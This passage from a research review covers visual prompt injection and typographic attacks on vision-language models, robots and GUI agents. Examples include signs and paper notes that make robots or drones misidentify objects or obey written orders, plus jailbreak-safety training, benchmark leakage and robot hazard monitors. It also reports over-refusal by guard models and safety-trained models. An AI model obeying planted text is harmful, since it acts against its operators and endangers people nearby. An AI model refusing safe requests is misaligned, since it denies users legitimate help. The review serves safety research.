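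The probability of "gray" is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%, so the text's answer is more likely even though the model gives the picture more weight. The other rows show how the probability changes with different evidence or weights.

| Illustrative case | e_T | e_V | β_T | β_V | s_J | Probability of "gray" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear text and picture | 5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
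| Some words replaced | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Picture blurred | 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Clear, but text has more weight | 5 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 92% |

### How far the formula reconciles the findings

The first row resembles what Barua and colleagues found in real models. In the next table, a ratio above 1 means that the text provides stronger evidence or receives more weight. The ranges cover the three datasets, and the evidence comes from undegraded inputs.

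| Model | Text evidence ÷ picture evidence | Text weight ÷ picture weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4–2.7 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.4–2.9 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.4–3.8 | 0.96–1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.9–3.1 | 0.56–0.65 |

The text supplied stronger evidence in every case, as expected, because the passages state the answer outright while the model has to work it out from the picture. Much of the apparent over-reliance on text may therefore be a reasonable response to clearer evidence. Qwen2.5-VL also had a bias toward text, which added to this advantage, while Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V had a bias toward pictures, which offset it. The bias toward text is less certain than the bias toward pictures. When the researchers fitted the weights to averages instead of individual questions, Qwen2.5-VL's ratio on real-world scenes fell from 1.44 to 1.09, while the other two models still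 clearly favored pictures.

The formula also explains how one model can favor different sources on different tasks. Qwen3.5 gave pictures more weight than text on all three datasets. It still favored the text on real-world scenes, where the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong as the picture evidence. On documents, where the text evidence was only 1.4 times as strong, it favored the picture.

Deng and colleagues' results fit this account, and they found that models tended to follow whichever source made them more certain. But evidence strength cannot explain why moving the text before the picture affected Phi-3.5, because the move does not change what either source shows by itself. That effect would have to come from how much weight the model gives each source. Barua and colleagues did not test Claude Sonnet or GPT-4o, so nobody has measured whether those models resisted false text because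 they saw the pictures more clearly or because they gave text less weight.

The formula does not easily explain the July 2025 results. A caption such as "A photo of a cat" is easy to read, so weak text evidence is probably not why InstructBLIP reports the picture when asked about the caption. The formula has no term for which source the question asks about. It could fit these results if the weights changed with the question, but Barua and colleagues did not test that. For now, it describes how models resolve a disagreement when the question does not name a source, and failing to report the requested source is partly a failure to follow instructions.

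### Text beside the picture and text inside it

Most of these experiments supply the text separately from the picture, whereas a typographic attack puts it in the picture. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) moved the instruction from the prompt into the image and found that this changed the models' behavior, while control images without the text gave nearly the same results as the originals. Models may therefore give the words on a sticky note in a picture a different weight than these experiments measured for typed text.

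The document questions give some indirect support for extending the result, because a scanned document is mostly embedded text. The models had to combine a typed passage with words they read from the image, and the formula predicted their choices better than on the other two datasets. Even mild blur moved Qwen3.5 from the document's answer to the passage's, as one would expect if the small print had become unreadable. But these questions involve a conflict between two texts, so they provide little evidence about a conflict between a word and an object's appearance.

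*SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a typographic attack. The researchers edited signs and other writing in 5,111 photographs and asked 20 models to estimate where each was taken. Each scene had an original version, one with the selected text removed, and three with different replacement text. A place name from another continent raised the median error from 282 km in the original photographs to 1,347 km. Compared with the version without the text, replacements that suited the region reduced the average error by 379 km, and conflicting place names increased it by 1,577 km. Unrelated text increased it by 959 km, but this text was also a misleading clue about the country, because the researchers had asked for it to be in a different language or script.

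On average, every model's estimate moved toward the place named on the false sign, as the formula predicts if embedded text counts as evidence. But each model's estimate moved closer in only 45% to 61% of the scenes that allowed this comparison. Models that were better at the task were also not always more resistant to false signs. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored higher than a smaller one on the original photographs (42.8 against 38.9 on a 100-point accuracy score) but lower with conflicting place names (25.5 against 29.0). This could mean that the larger model gives signs more weight, or that it reads them better.

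To tell which, the researchers would also need to measure how strongly each sign influences the model without the rest of the scene. SCAM has the same limitation because it has no photographs of the note alone. With those, researchers could fit the two weights and find out whether a model answers "taxi" because it gives words too much weight or just because the word is easier for it to recognize than the clock.

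## A simulated household robot that fetches the wrong object

When a classifier names the word on a sticky note instead of the object beside it, the mistake doesn't affect its next answer, but a robot can store the mistake and act on it later. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) traces such a mistake through a simulated household robot, from when the robot first sees a sticker to when it delivers the wrong object.

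The robot has to find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up, carry it to a given place and put it down. Each attempt is an episode, with its own home, object and starting position. The researchers used HomeRobot, a public benchmark that comes with an already trained robot and runs in the simulator Habitat. In each test episode, they put one sticker printed with the requested object's name on a flat surface along the robot's expected route. The sticker was closer to the start than the real object, which stayed in its usual place.

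### From a sticker to a delivery

The robot's software handles an object in five steps:

1. A detector called DETIC finds the items in the camera image and draws a box around each one.
2. CLIP compares the contents of each box with the request. If the highest CLIP score passes 0.28, the program labels that item as the requested object, whatever DETIC called it.
3. The program uses the camera's depth readings to store the label in a 3D map of the home, made of 5-centimetre cubes.
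4. A planner looks up the requested object in the map and steers the robot to that position.
5. The robot picks up the item, carries it to the destination and tries to put it down.

Here CLIP only scores how well each item matches one request, whereas in zero-shot classification it chooses between several names. A sticker with the word "cup" on it is a reasonable match for "cup", so the mistake is treating a good match as proof that the item is a cup.

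Without stickers, the requested object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that no threshold could accept the real object and reject the sticker, because both match the same name and should score about the same. But two things that match the same name can score differently, because a CLIP score also depends on the picture. Stickers might score higher, since Lin and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's models gave images of words an average score of 0.317 when comparing them with the same words as text. In that case, raising the threshold would exclude the real object before the sticker.

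### Why the mistake outlasts the sighting

Once the map marks a position as the requested object, the program never checks that label again. The planner relies on it at every later step, whether or not the sticker is in view. In several episodes, the robot saw the sticker early, explored for several more seconds, and then went back to pick it up.

The sticker was in view again when the robot picked up the object, although the robot did not use that view. The runs therefore don't show directly that the robot would still make the mistake if someone took the sticker away. The design implies that it would still drive to the stored position, and removing the sticker after the first sighting would easily test this.

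Iranmanesh and Liu proposed three fixes but did not test them. One is to run CLIP again just before the pick. This would probably repeat the mistake, because the sticker still carries the same word. Another is to store a label only after CLIP has confirmed it from several viewpoints, which has the same weakness if the sticker is legible from all of them. The third is to treat any item with printed text as suspect until another check confirms it. That addresses the cause, but a kitchen is full of packages with printed names, so the robot would need the other check often.

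### Forty wrong picks in 59 episodes

The robot picked up something other than the requested object in 40 of 59 episodes, or 67.8%. A rough 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n episodes is:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.678 ± 1.96 · √(0.678 × 0.322 / 59) ≈ 0.678 ± 0.119

This gives a range of about 56% to 80%. Iranmanesh and Liu call 67.8% an exact figure because they tested every episode that met their criteria. It is exact for those 59 episodes, with the stickers where they put them. The range estimates what to expect in similar episodes, but only roughly, because the 59 are not a random sample.

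They come from a set of 1,199, which the researchers sorted by how far the robot got without a sticker:

| Result without a sticker | Episodes | Tested with a sticker | Wrong picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not find the object | 860 | 0 | – |
| Failed to pick it up | 159 | 0 | – |
| Failed to reach the destination | 121 | 0 | – |
| Failed only to put it down | 49 | 49 | 33 |
| Completed the task | 10 | 10 | 7 |

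In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three it picked up a knife. The sticker was partly hidden behind the knife, so DETIC's box contained both, and CLIP matched the writing in the background. Bringing a knife instead of a cup is clearly more dangerous than bringing a sticker, but this happened in only 5% of the tested episodes, and by accident.

Only seven of the 40 wrong items reached their destination and stayed there. In the other 33 episodes, the robot carried the item to the destination but failed to put it down, as it had with the right object. The simulator also completes a pick whenever the robot is close enough, without modelling contact, whereas a real gripper might not be able to lift a sticker off a table.

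### A weakness the researchers had to build in

The original HomeRobot robot uses only DETIC, which according to Iranmanesh and Liu does not respond to written words, so stickers would have had no effect on it. They added CLIP to represent robots that recognize objects by matching pictures with text, such as the tidying robot TidyBot. They also misled EmbCLIP, a navigation system that other researchers had built on CLIP, so the weakness is not limited to their own design. The study shows what can happen when a robot lets CLIP overrule its detector and never rechecks the result. It does not show how many household robots work this way.

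The choice of episodes made it easier to attribute a wrong pick to the sticker, since testing a robot that already fails to find cups would be uninformative. But it also limits any estimate of risk, because the tested episodes are only 4.9% of the benchmark and had a route and view good enough for the robot to succeed. In the remaining episodes, a conspicuous sticker near the start might have attracted the robot, or the robot might have missed the sticker as well as the cup. The 40 wrong picks are 3.3% of all 1,199 episodes, which is a minimum for stickers placed like these, not an estimate of the overall rate.

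The sticker placement also favored the attack. Iranmanesh and Liu describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled, but they put the stickers on unobstructed surfaces, at a suitable height for the camera, facing the direction from which they expected the robot to come. The study does not show how often anyone would do this in a real home. The same mistake could in principle happen without an attacker, for example with a cardboard box labelled "cups", but the study did not measure that.

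The comparison also has two gaps. The paper attributes the failures without stickers to "the unmodified agent", which suggests that the researchers selected the episodes with the original detector. If so, adding CLIP could have changed some picks by itself. The researchers also report no test with a blank sticker. Neither gap is likely to explain the main result, because the robot nearly always picked the sticker, and ordinary objects never scored above 0.25 for the wrong name.

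### Signs that mislabel and signs that command

Most research on signs that mislead vehicles and robots covers commands as well as false labels. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests both on systems that use a vision-language model to make decisions.

The clearest mislabelling test of CHAI used a drone that searches for a particular police car. A CHAI sign on a civilian car made GPT-4o identify it as the police car in 92% of the images, compared with 77% for the earlier SceneTAP method. When the drone instead had to choose a safe roof to land on, CHAI succeeded in 73% of the images and SceneTAP in only 6%. SceneTAP was designed to make models misidentify things, and it evidently works much better when the decision is an identification. CHAI also had the advantage of searching for effective wording and colors, so its results don't show what an ordinary sign would do.

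To test commands, the researchers put a second vehicle in front of a small robot car and took photographs with the car's camera. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in about 4% of cases without a sign and in 88% to 93% of cases with a printed sign that said to go on. In one explanation, GPT-4o mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but still told the car to proceed because of the sign.

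*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of note in one setting. Three vision-language models were given photographs of a table and planned how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into colored baskets. No robot carried out the plans. The 5,670 trials covered 20 misleading notes and one neutral greeting. The results table gives the range across three wordings of the operator's request.

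| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for a place | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Contradiction of the request | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| Order that claims official authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Neutral greeting | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models mentioned the note in 99.9% of the trials where it led the robot to fetch the wrong object, so they had usually treated it as an instruction and followed it.

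The first row does not show that labels are harmless. The operator's request always stated the correct basket or the sorting rule, so the models did not need a label to find the destination. The notes also lay below the whole row of baskets, so a general label there did not clearly belong to any one of them. A fairer test would attach the wrong name to one basket and ask for that basket by name.

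Still, the contrast with the household robot makes sense, because CLIP can only score how well an image matches a text. A false name can mislead it, but it has no means of obeying an order. A language model that plans actions can be misled by a false name and can also obey a written order. Covering all detected text stopped every attack on the sorting task, but Samarakoon and colleagues point out that a robot that has to read medicine labels or shelf signs could not use this defence. Han, Wu and Chen (2026) showed in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* that text on signs can also delay a decision by making a model reason for longer.

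### Robots without a separate classifier

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action policy, a single model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Iranmanesh and Liu expect these policies to have the same weakness because their image encoders, such as the SigLIP encoder in OpenVLA, also learned from pictures matched with text. This is plausible, but the SCAM results for LLaVA and Gemma showed that how well an encoder resists misleading words is a poor guide to how well the system built on it does.

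The 2026 evidence on such policies concerns the instruction, not printed words. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without any instructions completed 44.6% of attempts on 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the view alone usually indicated what to do. A policy that hardly uses the request might also ignore a sticker that names the requested object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that policies can also fail in the opposite way, with shortcuts from the instruction overriding what the camera shows. Only a test with misleading words in the scene could determine how these tendencies affect a typographic attack.

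### Agents that trust the name of a button

An agent that operates a computer often receives both a screenshot and the page structure, a text list from the browser or phone of the buttons and fields on that screen. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the text in the list but not the screenshot. On one travel page, for instance, a control read "Reservations" in the screenshot but was labeled "Budget Truck" in the list.

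They measured how often a model gave up a correct reading of the screenshot:

gap = (right from the screenshot alone, but follows the false text when given both) / (right from the screenshot alone)

For text on web pages, the gap ranged from 30% to 75% across seven models and was 51% for GPT-5.4. Two people who did a sample of the same task followed the false text 3% of the time.

The effect on clicks depended on how the agent had to specify its target. Three general models that chose from the list clicked the falsely named element in 80% to 100% of cases. Two specialized agents that gave screen coordinates did so in 2% to 7%. Zhang and colleagues then changed the output format of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It followed the false text in 11% of cases when it gave coordinates, 90% when it gave a position in the list, and 98% when it gave the element's name. Much of the failure therefore comes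 from how developers require the model to specify its target.

An outdated record can cause the error without an attacker, as with the robot's map. On live websites, some tickers and clocks changed after the list was captured but before the screenshot was taken. Four models reported the list's old value in 38% to 88% of these cases, though there were only 42 cases.

Even without a map, a wrong click can have lasting effects. Zhang and colleagues gave three models false text at the first step of a task and accurate text from then on. When the task needed at least two steps, the models recovered from a wrong first click at most 3% of the time, because the click had already changed the page. Checking the chosen element against the screenshot before clicking, and looking for another if it didn't match, reduced the error rate from 96–100% to 56–75%. This check can work because the screenshot is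 still correct, whereas a household robot that looks again at a sticker sees the same false name.

For icons and other controls without text, five of the seven models mostly went by appearance even when the list conflicted with it, which counts against a general preference for text. But written targets seem easier for agents. *GUI-G²* (2025) attributes 63 of one model's errors to icons and 19 to text, and *Continual GUI Agents* (2026) suggests that agents fall back on their ability to read. Icons may also just be harder to interpret.

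The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) found that three models lost 27 to 56 points of accuracy when the instruction gave the target's position relative to another element instead of its name. Some of this loss must come from the added spatial reasoning. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) describes a more specific failure, in which models asked to enter full-screen mode searched the screen for those words instead of the control that turns it on.

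None of this tests a button whose visible caption is false. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which a harmless-looking button covers a hidden one that submits a payment. A person could fall for this too, because a caption is normally the best evidence of what a button does.

Because instructions usually repeat an element's caption, a program can often find the right element without seeing the screen. Chen and Jacucci (2026) tested this in *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding* on 32,646 steps from a collection of phone tasks, using only the text descriptions of the elements. A standard word-matching formula from search engines ranked the right element first in 55.7% of the steps, compared with 2.2% for guessing. On elements with no text, neither this formula nor any of five language-based models did better than chance.

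## VLSBench: safety questions that give away what the picture shows

A word-matching program can often find the right button on a phone because the instruction repeats the button's caption. Safety tests for vision-language models can have a similar flaw, called visual leakage. A typical test gives a model a picture and a question, then checks whether the model refuses or warns. If the question gives away what the picture shows, the model can pass without the picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues, who wrote *VLSBench* (2025), identified this flaw while trying to explain why safety training on text alone seemed to work as well as training on pictures and text together.

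### Safety training without pictures

The puzzle goes back to Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They used typed questions to train LLaVA models not to give harmful answers, and the models then resisted attacks that combined text with pictures. The training changed only the language model and left the image encoder alone. The method, called textual unlearning, minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

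L = −0.5 · L(harmful) + L(refusal) + L(ordinary)

L(harmful) is low when a harmful answer is likely, so the minus sign makes the model less likely to give such answers. L(refusal) is low when the model is likely to reply with something like "I cannot assist with this". L(ordinary) measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions have drifted from the original ones.

The table shows how often two kinds of picture-and-text attack succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B, according to the safety classifier LlamaGuard.

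| Training method | Training data | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning | Text only | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning | FigStep pictures with text | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Fine-tuning | FigStep pictures with text | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Fine-tuning | JailbreakV pictures with text | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that training on pictures brought no benefit and could take six times as much computing. The table supports a narrower conclusion. Fine-tuning on FigStep, which consists of pictures of written requests, worked poorly, but fine-tuning on the more diverse JailbreakV came within half a point of textual unlearning on the first attack and within five points on the second. The choice of examples mattered a lot, whether or not they included pictures.

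They think text-only training succeeds because the language model processes all the input, so teaching it to avoid harmful answers also covers requests that include pictures. Hu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the tests instead.

### Verdicts that stay the same without the picture

Hu and colleagues define visual leakage with the help of a judge J, a model that classifies an input as safe or unsafe. A pair leaks if the judge calls it unsafe with the picture and also without it:

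J(picture, question) = J(question) = unsafe

A request for a step-by-step guide to setting up an online gambling site would meet this definition if the judge objected to the request itself, regardless of the picture.

Two rates describe a whole benchmark of N pairs. The first is the share that the judge calls unsafe when it receives both parts:

R1 = (pairs with J(picture, question) = unsafe) / N

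The second, R2, is the share the judge calls unsafe both with the picture and from the question alone. The difference R1 − R2 is the share of pairs where the judge needed the picture to call them unsafe. It was under one point in each of the four existing benchmarks that Hu and colleagues checked. For SafeBench, R1 was 54.8% and R2 was 54.4%, so removing the picture reversed fewer than one in a hundred of the "unsafe" verdicts. However, the comparison covers only the pairs the judge flagged, and the judge missed 45% of SafeBench even with the picture.

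A model fine-tuned only on text should do well on such benchmarks, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B did. Its safe rate (the share of responses judged safe) was 96.4% on SafeBench and 99.6% on VLSafe. The best method that also trained on pictures reached 96.6% and 99.9%. Both methods scored so close to 100% that the tests could hardly have shown an advantage for either.

The judge may ignore pictures, in which case R1 and R2 would be equal for any benchmark, including one without leakage. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o, which guards against a fault in one judge but not against a weakness that both share. GPT-4o can at least use pictures to recognize danger. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions written not to reveal the danger, and it gave a suitable warning in 53.8% of the unsafe cases. It still missed nearly half, so it is an imperfect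 control. A wide gap between R1 and R2 on a benchmark without leakage would be stronger evidence that the judge uses pictures, because a judge that ignored them could not produce one.

Leakage also can't explain everything Chakraborty and colleagues found. Jailbreak in Pieces puts the harmful content in the picture and pairs it with generic text, yet textual unlearning cut its success rate by 68 points. Their own explanation, that the training made harmful answers less likely however the request arrived, fits that result better.

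Some benchmark pictures contain only rendered text, so they test reading rather than recognition of a dangerous scene. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies FigStep, the source of SafeBench, as harmless text with a harmful picture, because the typed instruction does not state the harmful request. If the instruction stated the request in full, it would leak the picture's content.

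### Harmless-sounding questions

VLSBench contains 2,241 pairs of questions and pictures in which the picture is supposed to be necessary. Hu and colleagues used an automated pipeline to rewrite harmful questions so that they sound harmless and only the picture shows the danger. Rewritten this way, the question about leaving bleach within a toddler's reach might become "Is this a good place to keep it?", with the bleach and the toddler visible only in the picture.

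| Model | Safe rate on VLSBench |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, text-only fine-tuning | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, fine-tuning with pictures | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, preference training with pictures | 27.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 26.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 49.8% |

Preference training teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. On VLSBench, the two methods that used pictures did clearly better than text-only training, which had matched them on the earlier benchmarks. Text-only training still doubled the original model's share of safe responses, so some of what it taught carried over. Even with the best of the three methods, 73% of the responses were unsafe.

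The text-trained model's drop from 96.4% on SafeBench to 14.0% on VLSBench suggests that it had been relying on the questions. But the pictures and topics changed along with the wording, so the comparison is not an intervention test. A cleaner test would keep each SafeBench picture and replace only its question.

Training a model on pictures also does not ensure that it learns to use them. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports that safety fine-tuning can teach vision-language models to rely on individual question words that happen to accompany refusals in the training set. Changing one word of a question could then undo the apparent safety. This text shortcut would help a model much more on a benchmark whose questions give away what the picture shows than on VLSBench.

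Hu and colleagues also reported that models were safer when they received a caption instead of the picture, which would fit with the models having learned to associate danger mainly with words. But when Lou and colleagues supplied captions with their own questions, one model's score on unsafe cases rose by 4.5 points while two others' scores fell by 5.5 and 10 points. The scores probably fell because a short description often omits the small detail that makes a scene dangerous.

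### A perfect score for refusing everything

VLSBench has no safe pairs, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model recognizes the dangers or refuses too readily.

In *Guarding with Judgment*, for example, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B answer questions while paired with different guard models that could block or restrict its answers. JudiAct is their own guard. In the table, the SIUO score counts only answers that are both safe and effective. The MSSBench score averages accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes, so refusing everything would give 50%.

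| Guard | VLSBench | MM-SafetyBench++ | SIUO | MSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 78.3% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 87.9% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 48.1% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 99.96% | 21.0% | 18.6% | 62.1% |
| JudiAct | 67.3% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 64.7% |

With GuardReasoner-Omni, the system scored as almost perfectly safe on VLSBench, but its scores fell sharply on two of the tests that also reward useful answers. Its MSSBench score was above 50% and higher than with no guard, so the guard was not simply refusing everything. Someone who used only VLSBench would have chosen GuardReasoner-Omni over JudiAct, which scored 33 points lower there but was far more useful elsewhere.

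He and colleagues measured 58.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B without a guard, well above the 13.8% that Hu and colleagues measured for Qwen2-VL. Newer models have probably improved, but the two groups used different judges, so the scores are not directly comparable.

Over-refusal may also have contributed to the reversed ranking of training methods. Lou and colleagues measured it in models trained on VLGuard, a safety training set that includes pictures. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B mostly learned to refuse. It answered only 54.5% of safe questions properly after the training, compared with 94.0% before, and its score on unsafe cases fell slightly, from 32.0% to 29.5%. The same training helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gained 10.5 points on unsafe cases and lost 5.5 on safe ones.

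Changing the instructions can instead make a model refuse less often. *VLSU* (Palaskar et al., 2026) reports that reframing the task cut Gemini 1.5's refusals of borderline requests from 62.4% to 10.4%, but also cut its refusals of unsafe requests from 90.8% to 53.9%. A benchmark with only unsafe requests would have missed the improvement on borderline ones.

### Clues in the picture file

Rewriting the questions can also shift the problem from the text to the pictures. Lou and colleagues list VLSBench among the benchmarks without realistic images. If unsafe training examples also tend to look generated, a model could learn to refuse generated-looking pictures without recognizing any danger. VLSBench could not be used to detect this, because it has no safe pictures in the same style.

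Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found a clue of this kind in MSSBench. Its chat section pairs each question with two photographs, one of a safe scene and one of an unsafe one. The safe photographs came from COCO, a standard research collection, while the unsafe ones came from the web and were usually larger. A rule that calls a scene unsafe whenever the photograph's longer side exceeds 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time, which matched or beat six of the seven commercial models they tested.

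They then selected 88 pairs of photographs with matching sizes. The table shows the accuracy of the rule and three of the models.

| Method | All 600 pairs | 88 size-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 50.0% |

The rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the models' accuracy hardly changed, so the models do not seem to have depended on image size. Barrios and Barrios also padded all the photographs to the same dimensions and retested four smaller open models. The two that ranked the scenes best did almost as well as before.

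The same caution applies to visual leakage. R1 and R2 show that a judge could reach its verdict from the question alone, so a high score is weak evidence of visual understanding. Some models with high scores may still have used the picture.

### Testing with the question alone

A question-only baseline reveals leakage more directly. The tester removes the picture, runs the same model and reports the result next to the normal score. Barrios and Barrios did this with 14 open models and several newer benchmarks. They used AUROC to measure how well each model's risk scores ranked unsafe cases above safe ones.

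| Benchmark | Question alone, best model | Question alone, median model |
|---|---|---|
| HoliSafe | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| MOSSBench and SIUO combined | 0.760 | 0.706 |
| ASIMOV | 0.758 | 0.650 |
| MSSBench, household simulator | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| MSSBench, chat | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| VSCBench | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In HoliSafe, the safe and unsafe versions of a case share one picture, so only the question can distinguish them. For 7 of the 14 models, the question alone gave a better ranking than the question with the picture. HoliSafe can still test whether a model recognizes a dangerous request, but its scores are poor evidence that the model understands a dangerous scene.

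The chat section of MSSBench and all of VSCBench use the same question for the safe and unsafe scenes. A model without the picture must then give both the same score, so the baseline is exactly 0.5. This design is stronger than rewriting questions until they sound harmless, because it works even when the wording is suspicious. A model that refuses because of the wording will be wrong about the safe scene.

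This also explains why two findings about MSSBench seem to conflict. Lou and colleagues, using the criteria from VLSBench, list it as having visual leakage, whereas Barrios and Barrios found that its chat questions contain no information about the correct label. Both can be true because a question can sound dangerous enough for a judge to flag it without indicating which of two scenes is dangerous.

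### Real photographs and answers that warn

Lou and colleagues built SaLAD, a benchmark of 2,013 real photographs with everyday questions, to avoid both questions that give away the picture and scoring that rewards refusal. It includes safe cases, and a response to an unsafe case counts as correct only if it identifies and explains the danger. The best of the 18 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 57.2% of unsafe cases, and the average was 30.7%. Newer models have since superseded all 18.

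The questions are not supposed to reveal the danger, and six annotators checked whether they did. Lou and colleagues also tested three models on a sample of 400 cases without the pictures. The scores below are for the unsafe cases.

| Model | With the picture | Without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 32.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.0% | 23.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 28.5% | 22.0% |

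VLSBench attributes the decline to its leak-free design, but the models kept more than 70% of their scores without the images. One likely reason is that a question's topic can suggest the right warning. In one example, a cyclist shows their gear before a 60-kilometre ride and asks for suggestions, and the danger is the missing helmet. A model that recommends a helmet to every cyclist could pass. A question-only baseline is therefore worth running even on a benchmark designed to prevent leakage.

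*CSR-Bench* (2026) also suggests that safety decisions are less stable when they depend on visual evidence instead of explicit words. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest average score on the benchmark's safety questions, followed by Gemini 3 Pro.

A model can score low on these tests even when it recognizes the danger. Barrios and Barrios describe a user who asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track. When they asked LFM2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, to label the scenes, the probability it gave to "unsafe" rose from 1.8% for the rail yard to 70.4% for the track. But when they asked only the user's question, it explained shutter speeds and did not mention the track.

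On 150 pairs of scenes, the same model gave the unsafe scene a higher risk score 92.7% of the time, but its ordinary answers mentioned a risk for only about a quarter of the scenes, whether safe or unsafe. Part of the difference comes from the prompt, because asking for a safety label tells the model to look for danger. VLSBench's questions are harmless by design, so they give no such reminder. Models' low scores on the benchmark probably reflect both failures to recognize a danger and failures to mention it.

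### Crossing two pictures with two questions

He and colleagues use a design that tests directly whether a model combines the picture with the question. They take two pictures and two questions and label all four combinations. In one case, the first picture shows a visibly damaged lifting sling and the second shows a different part of it without visible damage. One question is about lifting a load and the other about using the sling in a lesson without a load. Let f be 1 if the combination of picture and question creates a risk and 0 if it does not:

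| | Lifting a load | Lesson without a load |
|---|---|---|
| Visible damage | f₀₀ = 1 | f₀₁ = 0 |
| No visible damage | f₁₀ = 0 | f₁₁ = 0 |

The interaction measures whether the effect of changing the question depends on the picture:

Δ = (f₀₀ − f₀₁) − (f₁₀ − f₁₁) = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1

A model that uses only the question gives the same answer down each column, so the two brackets are equal and Δ is 0. A model that uses only the picture gives the same answer across each row, so both brackets are 0 and Δ is again 0. Neither model can get all four answers right when the true Δ is not 0.

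Sixty of the groups with settled labels had a nonzero Δ. Neither Qwen3-VL-4B nor Qwen3-VL-8B got all four risk labels right in any of them. JudiAct, which He and colleagues built on the 4B model and trained partly on groups of this kind, got all four right in 19.

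## HazardArena and LabHazVision: hazard monitors tested with and without the picture

A vision-language model can act as a safety monitor for a robot, checking planned actions and stopping the robot if one looks dangerous. The monitor normally receives a camera image and text, such as the user's request. If the text names the danger, the monitor may be able to pass a safety test without using the image. This is the visual leakage that Hu and colleagues designed VLSBench to avoid. Two studies from 2026 tested monitors with and without the image, so their results indicate how much the image helped.

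### Paired scenes and the monitor's prompt

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated household scenes for *HazardArena*. Both scenes in a pair require the same movement, but it is dangerous in only one. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a cooktop. The 51 dangerous tasks cover electrical, fire, chemical, food, privacy and property hazards, as well as injuries to people.

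The robots in the study needed a monitor. They ran on vision-language-action policies that the researchers had trained further on safe tasks only. On a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby and other harmless substitutes, one policy completed 46.0% of its attempts at safe tasks and 39.6% at the matching dangerous ones.

The monitor is a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B by default. A program queries it at the start of a task and then about every 20 control steps, because each answer takes about three seconds. If the monitor refuses, the program makes the arm hold still. The prompt asks whether the next step could cause harm and has fields for:

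- the task name
- the user's instruction
- the planned type of interaction, such as "insert" or "pour"
- the names of the object and its target (optional)
- the current step (optional)

Some of this text reveals the danger. The task names include "strike_baby_with_tool" and "mix_disinfectant_and_toilet_cleaner", and an instruction to place a phone on a cooktop sounds dangerous even without a picture. The instruction also changes between the two versions of a pair, so a monitor can often tell them apart from the text alone. The chat section of MSSBench prevents this by using the same question for both scenes.

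### What the picture added

Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of input. In the table, recall is the share of dangerous scenes in which the monitor refused, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe scenes in which it refused. The last column is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that always refuses, never refuses or refuses at random.

| Monitor | Input | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
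|---|---|---|---|---|
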